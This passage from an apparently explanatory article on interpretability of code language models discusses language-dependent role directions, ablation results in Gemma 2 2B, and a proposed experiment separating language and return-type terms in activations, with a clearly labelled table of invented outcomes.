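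Scores varied by language even though the training examples covered several languages. For steppers, the score was 0.97 in Python but only 0.68 in JavaScript. This gap could indicate an interaction between role and language, since one would expect similar scores if a role contributed the same vector in every language. It could also be because programmers write loops differently in the two languages. Vasson and colleagues warn that language and implementation are hard to separate in natural code, and they leave transfer to an unseen language for future work.

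There is little evidence that the models use these directions to write code. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a role's direction eliminated the role in 41 of 91 cases, but only two of the resulting programs passed their tests. Across the three models in this experiment, removing a role's direction did not clearly change the role in working programs more often than removing a random direction did.

### Crossing language with type

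Measuring the interaction directly requires examples of every type in every language. One could write fifty functions for each of four return types (whole number, text, true or false, and list of texts) and translate them all into Python, TypeScript and Rust, giving 600 programs across twelve combinations of type and language. Each prompt would leave out only the return type and place the gap at the end, as Lucchetti and Guha did. The model must have been trained to fill gaps.

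The function's name must not reveal the return type, so `f` is better than `count_words`. Rust requires type annotations for parameters, so the Python and TypeScript versions should have them too. The parameter types should differ from the return type, or the model could copy the annotation.

At each layer, the activation just before the missing annotation splits into a mean, a language term, a type term and an interaction term. Functions that return text differ from those that return numbers in more than their type, so each type needs many functions. Calculating the interaction term on each half of the functions and comparing the two results would show how much of it is noise.

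The last step is to subtract the interaction term from the activations of new functions and check whether the model still predicts the right type in the right spelling. The control would be to subtract a random vector of the same length. The table uses invented numbers to show four possible outcomes for a model that starts at 90% accuracy.

| Invented outcome | Interaction's share of variance | Accuracy without the interaction term | Accuracy after subtracting a random vector |
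|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 15% | 88% | 89% |
| C | 2% | 45% | 89% |
| D | 15% | 40% | 42% |

In outcome A, language and type would be additive for practical purposes at that layer. Outcome B would resemble the month terms that had a clear structure but no effect on the answer. In outcome C, the interaction would be small but the model would depend on it, so its share of the variance would understate its importance. Outcome D would show only that a disturbance of that size disrupts the model.

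The model's errors would also show which part of the concept it lost. If it writes `int` in a Rust function, it has kept the type but lost the language, and if it writes `String` for a whole number, the reverse is true. Subtracting the language term should mainly cause the first kind of error, and subtracting the type term the second.

If the outcome is C, a second set of prompts could show whether the interaction concerns the type itself or only its spelling. These prompts would contain the same functions but end with an English sentence such as "The value that this function returns is a", so that the right continuation no longer depends on the programming language. If the interaction matters before the annotation but not before the English answer, it would concern only spelling. If it matters in both places, that would mean the model represents the type itself differently in each language.
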